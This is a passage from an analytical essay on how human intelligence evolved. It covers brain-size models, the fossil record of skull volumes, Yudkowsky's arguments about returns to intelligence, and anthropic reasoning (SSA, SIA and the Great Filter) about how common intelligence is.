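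*Sizing up human brain evolution* (McElreath, 2018) describes how brain growth seems to delay the growth of the rest of a human child's body, which leaves the child small, vulnerable and unproductive for longer than a young ape. At some point, the benefit of another year of learning to adult success is smaller than the harm from the added risk of early death and the burden on parents.

Other individuals' intelligence can also make one's own less necessary, which would make *k* negative in the feedback model. With *k* = −0.5, the equilibrium falls from 1 to 0.67. González-Forero and Gardner point to naked mole rats, which among mole rats are the most specialised cooperative breeders and have the smallest relative brain size. They also mention contrary evidence that mammals have larger brains where others help care for the young, but argue that this cooperation differs because it ends when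 the young grow up. Being fed by others lets the young put more energy into their brains, whereas having a skilled partner may reduce the brain size an adult needs.

Free-riding can also stop knowledge from building up. Anyone who copies a discovery avoids the effort of making it, but a population that only copies discovers nothing new. When Muthukrishna and colleagues began their simulations with copiers who had no knowledge, solitary learners soon took over. Copying became worthwhile once these learners had discovered enough. Copying led to lasting growth in knowledge when learners chose the best-informed teachers, because accidental improvements then spread instead of disappearing.

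None of these limits necessarily stops knowledge from growing. Muthukrishna and colleagues suggest that once brains could grow no larger, people could still accumulate knowledge by dividing it among specialists and by teaching for longer. If most of the human take-off happened this way, it may not carry over to AI systems that can already draw on human knowledge.

### How to tell the models apart

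All of these explanations predict that humans should have large brains, so we can't use that fact to choose between them, but they make different predictions about mating. In Gavrilets and Vose's simulation, the runaway starts sooner and goes further when a few males father most of the young. In Muthukrishna and colleagues' simulation, very unequal reproduction also enlarges brains at first, but it makes cumulative culture less likely. Evidence of fierce competition for mates would therefore favour the arms race, while the cultural explanation would gain support if human ancestors were already fairly monogamous when their brains began to grow quickly.

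The cultural model also predicts a stronger correlation between brain size and group size in species that rely mainly on copying (0.72 in the simulations) than in those that rely mainly on solitary learning (0.42). Muthukrishna and colleagues take this as an explanation of why brain size goes with group size in primates but not in some other mammals. The two kinds of species differed more in how brain size related to the length of the extra learning period, which represented a long youth. Larger brains were weakly associated with a longer period in copiers (a correlation of 0.17) and more strongly associated with a shorter one in solitary learners (−0.53).

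The last prediction is useful because it is surprising. A letter in Inference (2021) proposes testing it on African mole rats, whose solitary species have larger brains than the highly social ones. If the model is right, the solitary species should also grow up faster. Octopuses and their relatives would be another test, because many live alone, die young and learn little or nothing from their parents. The 2026 finding that ecology, rather than social life, explains their brain sizes is consistent with the model, but a purely ecological explanation predicts the same thing. Comparisons between species remain the most common kind of test, according to *The reach of gene–culture coevolution in animals*, but they make it hard to separate cause from effect.

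*Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* uses a different kind of evidence, from human psychology. It identifies the arms race and cumulative culture as two social explanations whose formal models include feedback in which intelligence raises its own returns, and compares them using a game in which people share resources. We would expect people to use their understanding of others mainly to outmanoeuvre them if rivalry built the human mind, and mainly to decide whom to learn from and what to copy if culture built it.

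González-Forero and Gómez-Robles would instead choose between models by their numerical predictions of how brains and bodies grow over a lifetime and change over evolutionary time. This test is demanding because many models can produce a large adult brain, but few specify how large it should be at age five. Most of the feedback models do not yet make such predictions.

The pace of brain growth could help as well. Gavrilets and Vose's model predicts a long wait followed by a burst of growth. In González-Forero's model, brains grow after the modeller changes the challenges and the returns to learning, so the real pace would depend partly on how quickly these changed. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, report that brains grew mainly within species and that growth was faster in more recent lineages. Feedback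 with *k* above 1 would produce this kind of acceleration, but so would an environment that changed faster and faster.

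## The fossil record of brain size

Only fossils can show how quickly brains grew in the human lineage, and whether they ever stopped growing or shrank. The brain decays, but the inside of the braincase preserves its approximate size and outer shape. Researchers measure the volume of the braincase by filling it with seed or scanning it, and also make casts of its interior, called endocasts.

### What skulls can show

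The space inside a skull is slightly larger than the brain it held. In *Human brains have shrunk*, DeSilva, Fannin and colleagues (2023) convert each cubic centimetre (cc) of skull volume to 0.95 g of brain, so a skull of 1,350 cc held a brain of about 1,280 g. An endocast, which is a cast of the inside of the skull, doesn't show how many neurons the brain had or how they were connected. Two species with the same skull volume could therefore have differed greatly in ability, and an improvement in the brain's design might leave no trace in the fossils.

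Many skulls also come out of the ground broken or squashed. *Brain structure and function in Homo naledi* mentions seven reconstructions of a single *Homo erectus* skull and calls their accuracy "unknowable". *Evolutionary Pathways in Brain Morphology, Development, and Behavior in the Primate Lineage* gives a volume of about 1,165 cc for a 400,000-year-old skull from Ceprano in Italy, but pressure in the ground had distorted the skull's right side and made part of the brain look too wide.

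Relative brain size is even harder to estimate, because skulls are often found without the rest of the skeleton. Püschel and colleagues studied 285 skulls, 184 of which had no estimate of body mass. They gave each of these a value drawn at random from the known range for its species, taking account of date and region where they had enough specimens.

### From 450 to 1,350 cc

Hominins are humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees. The earliest had brains of about 350 cc, according to *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*. Australopith brains were about 450 cc and barely changed in size between 3.5 and 2 million years ago. In adults of one species, *Australopithecus africanus*, brain size ranged from 391 to 568 cc. *The Taung child and the biogeographic and palaeoclimatic drivers* compares this range with 307–461 cc in chimpanzees and 372–623 cc in gorillas. Hominins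 therefore walked upright for well over a million years with brains about as large as an ape's.

Brains began to grow rapidly with the genus *Homo*. In *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?*, DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues (2021) looked for changes in the growth trend across 985 dated skull volumes. Before about 2.1 million years ago, brains grew at a rate equivalent to 7% per million years. The rate then jumped to about 124% per million years, and fell to about 55% around 1.5 million years ago. These dates depend heavily on a few specimens. When the researchers included four skulls they had left out, from two small-brained species, the uncertainty ranges of the two dates overlapped.

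| Group | When they lived | Average skull volume (cc) |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest hominins | From about 7 million years ago | About 350 |
| Australopiths | 3.5 to 2 million years ago | About 450 |
| Neanderthals | Within the last 115,000 years | 1,459 (14 skulls, standard deviation 182) |
| Early *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 to 11,700 years ago | 1,458 (136 skulls, standard deviation 140) |
| Living people | Today | 1,328 (standard deviation 145) |

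*Through Time and Across Traits* reproduces a trend line through 233 skulls that shows brain size rising from about 405 cc 3 million years ago to 610 cc at 2 million, 930 cc at 1 million and 1,405 cc today. Brain size therefore grew by 51% per million years, or about 0.001% per generation, assuming 25-year generations. By comparison, guppy lines bred for large and small brains differed in brain size by 9% after two generations of selection.

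Human brains could have grown much faster than they did. In *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, Gingerich (2022) estimates that average brain size typically changed by 0.15 standard deviations from one generation to the next, or about 20 cc in early *Homo sapiens*. This is almost the same as the typical rate in field studies of living animals. If every change had been an increase, brains could have tripled in size in fewer than 100 generations. Most of the changes must have cancelled out, as we would expect if selection kept brains near an optimal size that changed very slowly.

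### Steady growth or jumps

In the 1970s Stephen Jay Gould and Niles Eldredge argued that species stay much the same for long periods and change in short bursts, often when a new species splits off. If brains followed this pattern, a new species would quickly reach the best brain size for its niche and then stay there, as in the investment model without feedback. A steady increase in brain size within a species would mean that slightly larger brains kept giving its members a net advantage over hundreds of thousands of years.

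Püschel and colleagues showed that brain size increased mainly within species. They split each skull's age into two numbers: the average age of its species, and how much older or younger the skull was than that average. After allowing for body mass and ancestry, they found that the second number predicted skull volume, but the first did not, and neither did the number of past splits in the species' family tree. Brain size increased faster in more recent species (a correlation of 0.74), and fastest in Neanderthals.

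Püschel and colleagues repeated their analyses with 1,000 different combinations of family trees, dates, body masses and species labels, so no single disputed fossil determines their result. The result still depends on where researchers draw the lines between species. If they split a slowly changing population into an earlier and a later species, some of the increase in brain size within a species gets counted as a difference between species. Using random body masses is another weakness, because it would hide any link between brain and body size within a species. That link is weak in living primates, though, so the random masses may have hidden little.

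*Endocranial volumes and human evolution* disagrees, arguing that processes within species would have produced a smoother increase. It finds long periods without growth remarkably often, both within regions and across Africa, Asia and Europe. Gingerich grouped skulls into intervals of 100,000 years, without dividing them by species, and found that brain size was fairly stable from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, grew until 1.5 million years ago, was stable again until 0.7 million years ago, and then grew until about 10,000 years ago.

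Whether growth accelerated depends partly on how we measure it. The trend line above rises at a constant percentage rate, but in cubic centimetres it accelerates, adding about 210 cc between 3 and 2 million years ago, 315 cc in the next million years and 480 cc in the last. Püschel and colleagues worked with logarithms, so this effect doesn't explain the acceleration they report. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* also found acceleration in brain size relative to body size.

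The studies agree fairly well that brains began to grow quickly between about 2.5 and 2 million years ago and that they grew in the last 700,000 years. The record between 1.5 and 0.7 million years ago is unsettled, which matters for the models of feedback. If intelligence keeps raising its own returns, brain growth should not stop for 800,000 years and then restart by itself, unless it depended on rare mutations, as in Gavrilets and Vose's simulation. If Gingerich's second pause is real, something else probably restarted growth, such as a new source of food or a new way of life.

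### Have brains shrunk since the ice age?

DeSilva and colleagues (2021) also found that brains began to shrink about 3,000 years ago, plus or minus about 2,000 years. They estimated a rate equivalent to losing 11% in 3,000 years, about 50 times as fast as brains had grown during their fastest period of growth. They suggested that people in complex societies needed less brain tissue because they could rely on other people's knowledge and on group decisions. In the feedback model, this would make *k* negative.

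Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction in brain size?*, objected that the sample was unsuitable. They counted 578 skulls from the last 100 years but only 23 from 5,000 to 1,000 years ago, and those 23 came from places as far apart as England, Mali and China. Complex societies arose at different times in different regions, so a good test must follow each region separately. Of the most recent skulls, 165 came from Australian hunter-gatherers, who had not taken up farming. When Villmoare and Grabowski replaced individual skulls with averages for each 100-year interval, they found no change near 3,000 years ago. They concluded that human brain size had been stable for 300,000 years.

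DeSilva and colleagues replied in 2023 that this kind of averaging can give one odd skull from a thinly sampled century as much weight as hundreds from a well-sampled one. They removed a problematic collection of recent skulls, added others and still found a decline of 100–150 cc. The result changed little when they replaced their figure for living people with an average of 1,349 cc, from 5,288 skulls in 122 populations. They also listed 19 earlier studies that reported declines averaging 8.5%.

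The decline in brain size is probably real, since it appears in comparisons with several samples of recent people. Its date is much less certain. A comparison of skulls from before and after the ice age can't show when the change happened, and there are still few skulls from the critical period. Lighter bodies explain only a little of the decline. DeSilva and colleagues cite an estimate that the loss of about 5 kg in body mass would have reduced brain volume by 22 cc.

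A smaller brain isn't necessarily less capable. *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities* points out that culture and technology advanced over the last 10,000 years while brains became about 10% smaller. But people inherit most of their technology from earlier generations, so technological progress is weak evidence of whether individuals became better or worse at solving problems. In the investment model, brains would shrink if cognition became less useful, if brain tissue became harder to support, or if a better design allowed a smaller brain to do the same work. We can't tell from skull volumes which of these happened.

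### Small brains in the genus *Homo*

Not every human species evolved a large brain. *Homo floresiensis* lived on the Indonesian island of Flores between about 100,000 and 50,000 years ago. It was about a metre tall and had a brain of around 430 cc, yet *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* attributes sophisticated tools to it. *Homo naledi*, from South Africa, had a brain of 465–610 cc and lived at the same time as Neanderthals and possibly the first *Homo sapiens*. Both species had brains about 30–40% as large as those of some of their contemporaries.

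Their ancestors may never have had large brains, or their brains may have shrunk. Shrinkage would not be unusual, since *Reconstructing the ups and downs of primate brain evolution* lists reported decreases in birds, bats, elephants, hippopotamuses and the cattle family. Animals stranded on islands often become smaller, which explains some of these cases but not all. Brain tissue might also be harder to support on an island with little food, which would raise *c*.

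Whether the brains of these species stayed small or shrank, their history counts against the idea that larger brains always gave a net advantage in human lineages. If they stayed small, whatever enlarged the brains of other humans was missing or too weak for more than a million years. If they shrank, selection favored smaller brains than earlier generations had. The feedback model with a threshold allows both large and small brains, even in similar niches.

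These species died out while we survived, but their brain size may not be the reason, since Neanderthals had brains as large as ours and died out too. We can also infer little from a species' extinction about whether its larger-brained members had left more young than its smaller-brained ones.

*Meaning-making behavior in a small-brained hominin, Homo naledi, from the late Pleistocene* argues that *Homo naledi* shared some complex behaviour with larger-brained humans, although other researchers dispute the evidence. If the claim is right, brain organisation matters more than volume alone would suggest, and a tripling in brain size is a poor measure of how much ability rose. The extra tissue could still have been useful. The paper accepts that an organ that uses so much energy would not have grown unless larger brains were reliably associated with survival or reproduction.

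### Did better design make brains grow?

Yudkowsky uses brain size to argue that returns to intelligence stayed high throughout human evolution. Suppose a mutation lets an animal's brain do the same work with 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If more thinking would barely benefit the animal, selection will shrink the brain and free the energy for other uses. If more thinking is still valuable, the brain will grow, because each bit of brain tissue now provides more benefit for the energy it uses.

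Human brains grew to about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and Yudkowsky thinks their design improved as they grew. He infers that neither the cognitive return on brain tissue nor the fitness return on cognition fell sharply.

We can check this by adding design quality to the investment model. An animal that invests *x* has ability *ex*, where *e* is the ability that each unit of investment provides, and each unit has a cost of 1. In the table, which again uses invented numbers, a better design doubles *e* from 1 to 2.

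| How fast returns diminish | Benefit | Best *x* with the old design | Best *x* with the better design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very fast | 55(1 − exp(−*ex*)) | 4 | 2.35 |
| Moderately | 5 ln(1 + *ex*) | 4 | 4.5 |
| Slowly | 4√(*ex*) | 4 | 8 |

As Yudkowsky says, a better brain design leads to a smaller brain if returns diminish very fast. If design improved and nothing else changed, the growth of the human brain would rule out returns that diminish this fast.

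But other things probably did change. Early *Homo* seems to have eaten better food than its ancestors, and *Shrunken Social Brains?* describes the view that cooking supplied much of the energy for larger brains. The niche may also have become more demanding, with larger groups, harder hunting or more to learn. In the original investment model, the best investment is *B*/*c* − 1, so it rises from 1 to 4 if *B* rises from 2 to 5 while *c* stays at 1, or if *c* falls from 1 to 0.4 while *B* stays at 2. Either change makes the investment four times as large without any improvement in design.

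Yudkowsky has a separate reason to believe that brain design improved. He argues that selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so evolution should have needed much less time if a human required only an enlarged australopith brain. The guppy experiments support his premise about speed. But brains would also have grown slowly if the food supply or the demands of the niche changed slowly, and in González-Forero's model brains grow in response to changed conditions.

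This alternative weakens the evidence for better design more than it weakens the evidence against sharply falling returns. With the design unchanged, raising investment from 1 to 4 requires the ratio of benefit to cost to rise about 20-fold on the curve in the first row, but only 2.5-fold on the curve in the second. Food that was easier to get is therefore unlikely to have enlarged the brain fourfold on its own if returns were falling as fast as in the first row.

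Changes of niche could more easily have kept brains growing over millions of years, even if returns fell quickly within each niche, because a new niche can move the point at which returns run out. In Yudkowsky's example, a hunter already clever enough to outwit the average deer gains nothing from outwitting it more thoroughly. If such hunters began to compete mainly with one another, or to depend on skills that took years to learn, more intelligence would become useful again.

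He also concludes, more modestly, that human evolution is evidence against theories in which every step up in intelligence needs many times more computing power, since brain size increased by much less than a hundredfold from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens*. This seems right, although nobody has a scale for measuring how much more intelligent humans became.

Yudkowsky concedes that returns may have levelled off recently. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than living people, so he doubts that recent selection for larger brains has been strong. He thinks it plausible that improvements in brain design have recently made brains smaller. If so, people would not necessarily have become less intelligent, but either the fitness return on cognition or the cognitive return on brain tissue would have fallen well below its earlier level. The evidence that brains have shrunk since the ice age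 makes this concession more important now than when he wrote it, although poorer food or a less demanding niche could also have caused the shrinkage.

### The argument from mutations

Yudkowsky's other argument concerns how much each genetic improvement must have helped. Suppose a new mutation gives its carriers an advantage *s*, so that they leave on average 1 + *s* times as many offspring as other members of a population of *N*. At first only one individual has the mutation, and it may die young or fail to pass the mutation on through bad luck. The chance that the mutation eventually spreads to everyone is only about 2*s*. If it does spread, it takes about

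2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations.

The time depends on the logarithm of population size because the mutation spreads by multiplying. It takes about ln(*N*)/*s* generations to grow from one copy to a large share of the population, and about as long again to replace the last of the old version. With an advantage of *s* = 0.03 in a population of *N* = 500,000, the total is 875 generations. The table shows the times for smaller advantages in the same population, assuming 25-year generations.

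| Advantage *s* | Chance of spreading | Generations needed | Years needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 6% | 875 | 22,000 |
| 0.01 | 2% | 2,600 | 66,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.2% | 26,000 | 660,000 |
| 0.0001 | 0.02% | 260,000 | 6.6 million |

A mutation with an advantage of 0.0001 would take longer to spread than the roughly six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, and it would almost certainly disappear first. Yudkowsky uses this to argue against the idea that intelligence became much harder to improve as brains got better, but that selection made up for it with a huge number of mutations that each did very little. He argues that even if human genetic change has sped up a hundredfold since the start of farming, as has been claimed, each new mutation must still have brought a noticeable advantage to spread.

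This rules out that human intelligence came from new mutations that each had a negligible effect on reproduction. But the limit applies to each mutation's reproductive advantage, which combines the cognitive return with the fitness return. Later mutations could therefore have added less ability than earlier ones if the same gain in ability had come to matter more for reproduction. Yudkowsky accepts that this could happen under sexual selection, when everyone competes for the partner who seems even slightly cleverer. An arms race between rivals could have the same effect.

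The formulas also describe mutations that start from a single copy, but much of evolution acts on genetic variants that many individuals already carry. Mery and Kawecki's fruit flies evolved to learn well within two dozen generations, far fewer than the 875 in Yudkowsky's example. Selection can work this quickly by making many existing variants slightly more common at once. Each may have a tiny effect, and a variant that a tenth of the population already carries is much less likely to disappear by chance than a new mutation. Human brains could have grown in the same way, so individual variants need not have brought large advantages.

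The formulas also don't show how often helpful mutations arise. If mutations that improve the brain became rarer, evolution would slow down even if each one that spread brought a large advantage. Some mutations also help only individuals who already have another mutation, so they can't spread widely until the other is common. If ten mutations each had an advantage of 0.03, and each began to spread only after the one before it had finished, the whole series would take about 8,750 generations, or 220,000 years. Yudkowsky thinks this kind of delay explains why human brains still look like enlarged chimpanzee brains, even if selection on them was very strong.

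### The longer record

The human lineage covers only a small part of the history of brains. Jerison, Early and colleagues (2025) published 172 scanned endocasts of extinct and living animals, spanning 60 million years, in *Digitized endocasts and brains*. They calculated encephalization quotients for these animals, but offer the collection mainly for further research.

Vertebrate brains can evolve to be smaller as well as larger, as reported decreases in groups other than primates show. Even in primates, a general trend towards larger brains has largely been assumed, according to *Reconstructing the ups and downs of primate brain evolution*. The maximum brain size on Earth could also have kept rising without any general advantage to larger brains. If early brains were close to the minimum that an animal needs, and each lineage was later as likely to gain brain tissue as to lose it, some lineages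 would still have drifted to much larger brains.

A common claim is that relative brain size stagnated during the age of the dinosaurs, which ended 66 million years ago, and rose only afterwards. Jerison and colleagues' collection starts a few million years too late to test this. Even if the claim is true, intelligence could still have been useful to dinosaurs. Song and colleagues found that warm bodies and large newborns are associated with large brains in living vertebrates, so animals with cooler bodies or smaller young might have struggled to support larger brains.

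The encephalization quotient can fall because bodies grow, just as it can rise because they shrink. After the extinction opened niches for large animals, some mammals evolved much bigger bodies. If a lineage's body mass became ten times as large while its brain only doubled, its encephalization quotient would fall by about half, calculated with the exponent of 0.59 that Grabowski and colleagues estimated for primates. Someone who looked only at the quotient would think the returns to cognition had fallen, even though the animals had twice as much brain tissue.

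## What our own existence says about how common intelligence is

Fossils show how brains grew in one lineage on one planet. To find out how often life leads to human-level intelligence, we would want to look at many planets with life and count how many have it. We have looked at only one, and as Carter pointed out, it was bound to have intelligence because we live on it. *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (Neal, 2006) gives a more familiar example of such a selection effect, a telephone poll, which can't reveal the opinions of people without telephones.

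### Easy and hard intelligence

Shulman and Bostrom describe a "Non-hard Intelligence" scenario, in which small improvements lead smoothly from the simplest nervous systems to brains like ours, and most planets with life end up with human-level intelligence. In their "Hard Intelligence" scenario, workable designs are rare and no smooth path leads to them, so only one in 10^1000 planets with life produces human-level intelligence. On Wright's landscape, selection could move a lineage steadily uphill from a worm to a human in the first scenario, but nearly every lineage would stay on a low peak in the second.

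Every civilisation in either scenario finds that intelligence evolved on its own planet, so Moravec's argument can't tell the two apart.

Hard Intelligence is compatible with our existence only if the universe is so much larger than the part we can see that intelligence arises somewhere anyway. *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* puts the number of stars in the observable universe at about 10^22. If those were the only stars, and each had one planet with life, the chance of even a single civilisation under Hard Intelligence would be about 10^−978. A large enough universe is a serious possibility, since theories in which the early universe expanded extremely fast imply that the universe is infinite.

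### God's Coin Toss

Philosophers disagree about what we can learn from our existence. According to the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were drawn at random from all the observers in your reference class, which might be "humans" or "intelligent beings". Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), your existence is also evidence for hypotheses on which there are more observers like you.

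A thought experiment called God's Coin Toss illustrates the difference. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If tails, he creates 1,000 people, in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You know these rules and see that the number on your door is 10 or lower. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

With SSA, you begin at one half, because the coin is fair and you would find yourself in some room either way. Your room number then counts as evidence. After heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but after tails, only 1% of people are. The probability of heads is therefore

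(1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/100) = 100/101.

Under SIA, you multiply the probability of each outcome by the number of people who could be you. Before you see your room number, that number is ten if the coin landed heads and 1,000 if it landed tails, so tails is 100 times as likely as heads. Once you know that you are in one of the first ten rooms, the number is ten in either case, so the probability of heads is one half.

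| Rule | Chance of heads before you see your room number | Chance of heads afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| SIA | 1/101 | 1/2 |

### The two rules applied to intelligence

Suppose we start out thinking Hard and Non-hard Intelligence are equally likely. If our reference class is "evolved intelligent beings", all its members live on planets where intelligence evolved in both scenarios. Under SSA, the odds therefore stay even, because we would expect to find that intelligence evolved on our planet in either case.

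SIA, by contrast, favors Non-hard Intelligence by a factor of about 10^1000, because that hypothesis implies about 10^1000 times as many planets with observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom point out that other evidence could hardly change this result. Even if it made Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion times as probable as Non-hard Intelligence, someone using SIA should still be willing to bet ten billion dollars against one cent that intelligence is not hard to evolve.

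SSA lets us learn from traits that observers don't need. In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman gives the example of sonar, which bats have, but we could have evolved on a planet where no animal had it. If we initially thought it equally likely that 1% or 100% of planets with observers like us also have sonar, finding it on Earth would make the 100% hypothesis 100 times as likely as the 1% hypothesis. People who use SSA therefore look for evidence in the timing of our evolution or outside our own line of descent, such as in clever animals that evolved separately.

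### Objections to SSA

SSA can give almost any answer, depending on who belongs to the reference class. In God's Coin Toss, if the class contains only people who know that they are in the first ten rooms, the probability of heads stays at one half. Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, imagines that God creates ten humans after heads, and ten humans plus 990 chimpanzees after tails. If you are a human in one of the first ten rooms and use SSA, you have to decide whether chimpanzees count as observers before you can work out the probability of heads, even though you know that you aren't a chimpanzee.

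The same problem affects the two scenarios. If we count all animals as observers, human-level observers are a vastly smaller share of the class under Hard Intelligence, because almost no planet with animals has a civilisation. Our being human-level observers would then be strong evidence against that scenario, much as it is under SIA. SSA is neutral only if we exclude animals that didn't reach human-level intelligence, such as worms, fish and apes.

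Bostrom replies that choosing a reference class is like choosing a prior probability, which many people accept as partly subjective. Neal finds this unconvincing, and I think he has the stronger argument, because a prior expresses a belief about the world and a reference class doesn't.

SSA also leads to the Doomsday Argument. Bostrom derives the argument's key premise from SSA in *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*. About 60 billion people have been born so far, and Olum supposes that the final total will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion. Under SSA, being among the first 60 billion is 1,000 times as likely if the total is small, so someone who had put the chance of an early end at 10% would have to raise it to 99%. SIA cancels this increase, because a longer-lasting humanity also has 1,000 times as many people you could have been.

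Olum points out a stranger consequence. Suppose a nearby star has a 90% chance of exploding, and we firmly resolve to colonise space if it does. An explosion would then lead to a huge future population and make us extraordinarily early humans, so SSA implies that the star probably won't explode. The same reasoning applies even if the star has already exploded but its light hasn't reached us yet. Bostrom argues that this isn't as bad as it seems, but Olum takes it as a reason to reject the whole line of thought.

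### Objections to SIA

SIA treats your existence as something that might not have happened. Olum defends this by comparing God's Coin Toss with two experiments on a large pool of volunteers. In one, the experimenter fills either ten or 1,000 rooms with people picked at random, so finding yourself in a room is good evidence that she filled 1,000. In the other, she always includes you, so being in a room is no evidence of how many she filled. Olum thinks God's Coin Toss is like the random version, because everyone in it can reason in the same way, whereas the other version guarantees one person a place.

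Critics doubt that there is any pool of possible people from which reality picks. *Who observes being you and do they cheat in SIA* discusses an objection by Jason Roy, which imagines an urn of a million numbered people. A coin toss decides whether one person or 999,999 of them are drawn, and we then hear the number of someone who was drawn. The number is no evidence about how the coin landed, since we would have heard some number either way. The disagreement is about whether learning that you exist is like hearing some number or like hearing that your own number was drawn.

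Neal argues for SIA's answer without relying on possible people. Imagine that a dozen intelligent beings live in the atmosphere of every star, whatever happens on its planets. To those in our sun, Earth is just the planet that happens to be nearby. If they discovered humans here, they would reasonably conclude that intelligence is probably common on planets. We would have the same evidence, so it would be odd for us to disagree. A supporter of SSA can restore agreement by putting both kinds of being in one reference class, but the conclusions then depend on the number of star-dwellers, which seems irrelevant to how easily intelligence evolves on planets.

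Bostrom's main objection to SIA is the Presumptuous Philosopher thought experiment. Suppose two theories of the universe fit the evidence equally well, but one predicts ten trillion intelligent species and the other only ten. A philosopher who uses SIA is a trillion times as confident in the first theory, and will keep believing it whatever experiments show, because the chance that an experiment is faulty is far greater than one in a trillion.

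Neal's reply depends on how the theories differ. If they predict different densities of intelligence in the same universe, the star-dwellers support the philosopher. If they predict universes of different sizes, no outside observer can settle the matter, and Neal doubts that we have any sound basis for the prior probabilities. Olum has suggested making a theory's prior probability inversely proportional to the size of the universe it predicts, which would exactly cancel the extra weight SIA gives to large universes. Neal calls this contrived, though he considers equal priors just as arbitrary.

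Infinite worlds make the problem worse. Shulman and Bostrom note that if you give any positive probability to a world with infinitely many observers like you, SIA raises that probability to 1. Some supporters of SIA accept this. But in an infinite universe, there would be infinitely many observers like us under both Hard and Non-hard Intelligence, so we can't tell which is true by counting them unless we have a further rule for comparing infinite populations.

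### Using everything you know

Neal would replace both rules with Full Non-indexical Conditioning, in which you ask how likely it is, under each hypothesis, that someone exists with exactly your memories, including trivial ones. You don't assume you are a random sample, so you don't need a reference class.

Neal's method usually gives the same answer as SIA, often with simpler reasoning. Each planet with intelligence has some tiny chance of producing a person with your memories, so a universe with more such planets is more likely to contain one. For an example of the simpler reasoning, consider that Earth has about 10^21 times as many bacteria as humans. SSA alone counts heavily against the hypothesis that bacteria are intelligent, because if they were, you would almost certainly have been one. If you also accept SIA, it makes the hypothesis 10^21 times as likely, and SSA then cancels the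 increase. With Neal's method, the probability of the hypothesis never changes, because intelligent bacteria would not affect the chance that someone has your memories.

Neal's argument also has trouble with infinite universes. In an infinite universe, someone with your memories exists whether intelligence is easy or hard, so your memories are no evidence either way. He recommends ignoring infinite universes for now because he thinks they are unlikely to matter for questions about our own neighbourhood. This is a weakness here, because Hard Intelligence is credible only in an enormous universe. But that universe could still be finite, and Neal estimates that exact duplicates of you would become likely only in a universe vastly larger than Hard Intelligence requires.

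### Late arrival and an empty sky

The self-indication assumption (SIA) favours hypotheses that predict more observers with our particular observations, not just more observers in general. This limits how easily intelligence can evolve under the hypotheses it favours. Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, there would be more civilisations but fewer that arose as late as ours. Shulman and Bostrom infer that SIA may favour an intermediate difficulty, at which intelligence typically takes several billion years to evolve and appears on many, but not all, planets with life.

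We also see no sign of other civilisations. Neal estimates that a species spreading at 1% of the speed of light could reach most of the galaxy in about 10 million years, a small fraction of the galaxy's age. If civilisations were very common, one would probably have settled the Earth before humans evolved, or at least become visible to us. *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* illustrates the resulting trade-off with three possible frequencies of civilisations.

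| One civilisation per | Expected number in the observable universe | Observers like us, before allowing for interference | Fits an empty sky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^10 stars | 10^12 | 10^20 | Almost certainly not |
| 10^20 stars | 100 | 10^10 | Plausibly |
| 10^30 stars | 10^−8 | 1 | Yes |

The third column is relative to the last row. SIA strongly favours the middle row, the highest of these frequencies at which we might still see no other civilisations. In the full calculation, which assumes that travel between galaxies is possible, other civilisations will on average have colonised 95% of the space within our reach before we get there.

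One civilisation per 10^20 stars is far more common than one per 10^1000 planets, but it would still make ours the only one in many millions of galaxies. SIA therefore rules out Hard Intelligence without showing that most planets with life produce intelligence.

Neal expresses the same trade-off in a formula. Let *p* be the chance that someone with your memories evolves if no other species interferes, and suppose that the same unknown factors make other civilisations more or less likely. The expected number that interfere is then *fpV*, where *f* reflects how readily civilisations survive and spread, and *V* how much opportunity they have had to reach us. The chance that someone like you exists is

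*p* × exp(−*fpV*).

With *f* and *V* fixed, this is highest when *fpV*, the expected number of interfering species, is 1. It is then about four times as high as when the expected number is 0.1, and about 800 times as high as when it is 10. If we expect about one such species, the chance of there being none is about 37%, so an empty sky is unsurprising.

The model also bears on returns to intelligence, because *p* combines many steps and only some of them involve intelligence. Neal considers a single step whose probability we initially put at about 0.111 on average, with a likely range of 0.04 to 0.25. If other species could never interfere, our existence would raise the average to 0.137. With a large potential for interference (*V* = 10), the average stays at 0.111, so we learn almost nothing about that step from our existence. If we were uncertain over hundreds of orders of magnitude, as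 someone who takes Hard Intelligence seriously is, our existence would still make the most extreme possibilities very unlikely.

### Barriers behind us and ahead of us

Robin Hanson coined the term "Great Filter" for whatever stops lifeless planets from producing visible civilisations. *The Great Filter* distinguishes an early filter, which comes before our stage of development, from a late one, which we have yet to face. The evolution of intelligence could be part of an early filter. A late filter might be war or the difficulty of travelling between stars.

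Suppose, for illustration, that one planet in a trillion produces a visible civilisation. This could be because one planet in a billion reaches our stage and one in a thousand of those becomes visible, or because one in a thousand reaches our stage and one in a billion of those becomes visible. The second possibility has a million times as many civilisations like ours, so SIA multiplies the odds in its favour by a million. Someone who had given it a probability of 0.1% would end up favouring it by about 1,000 to one.

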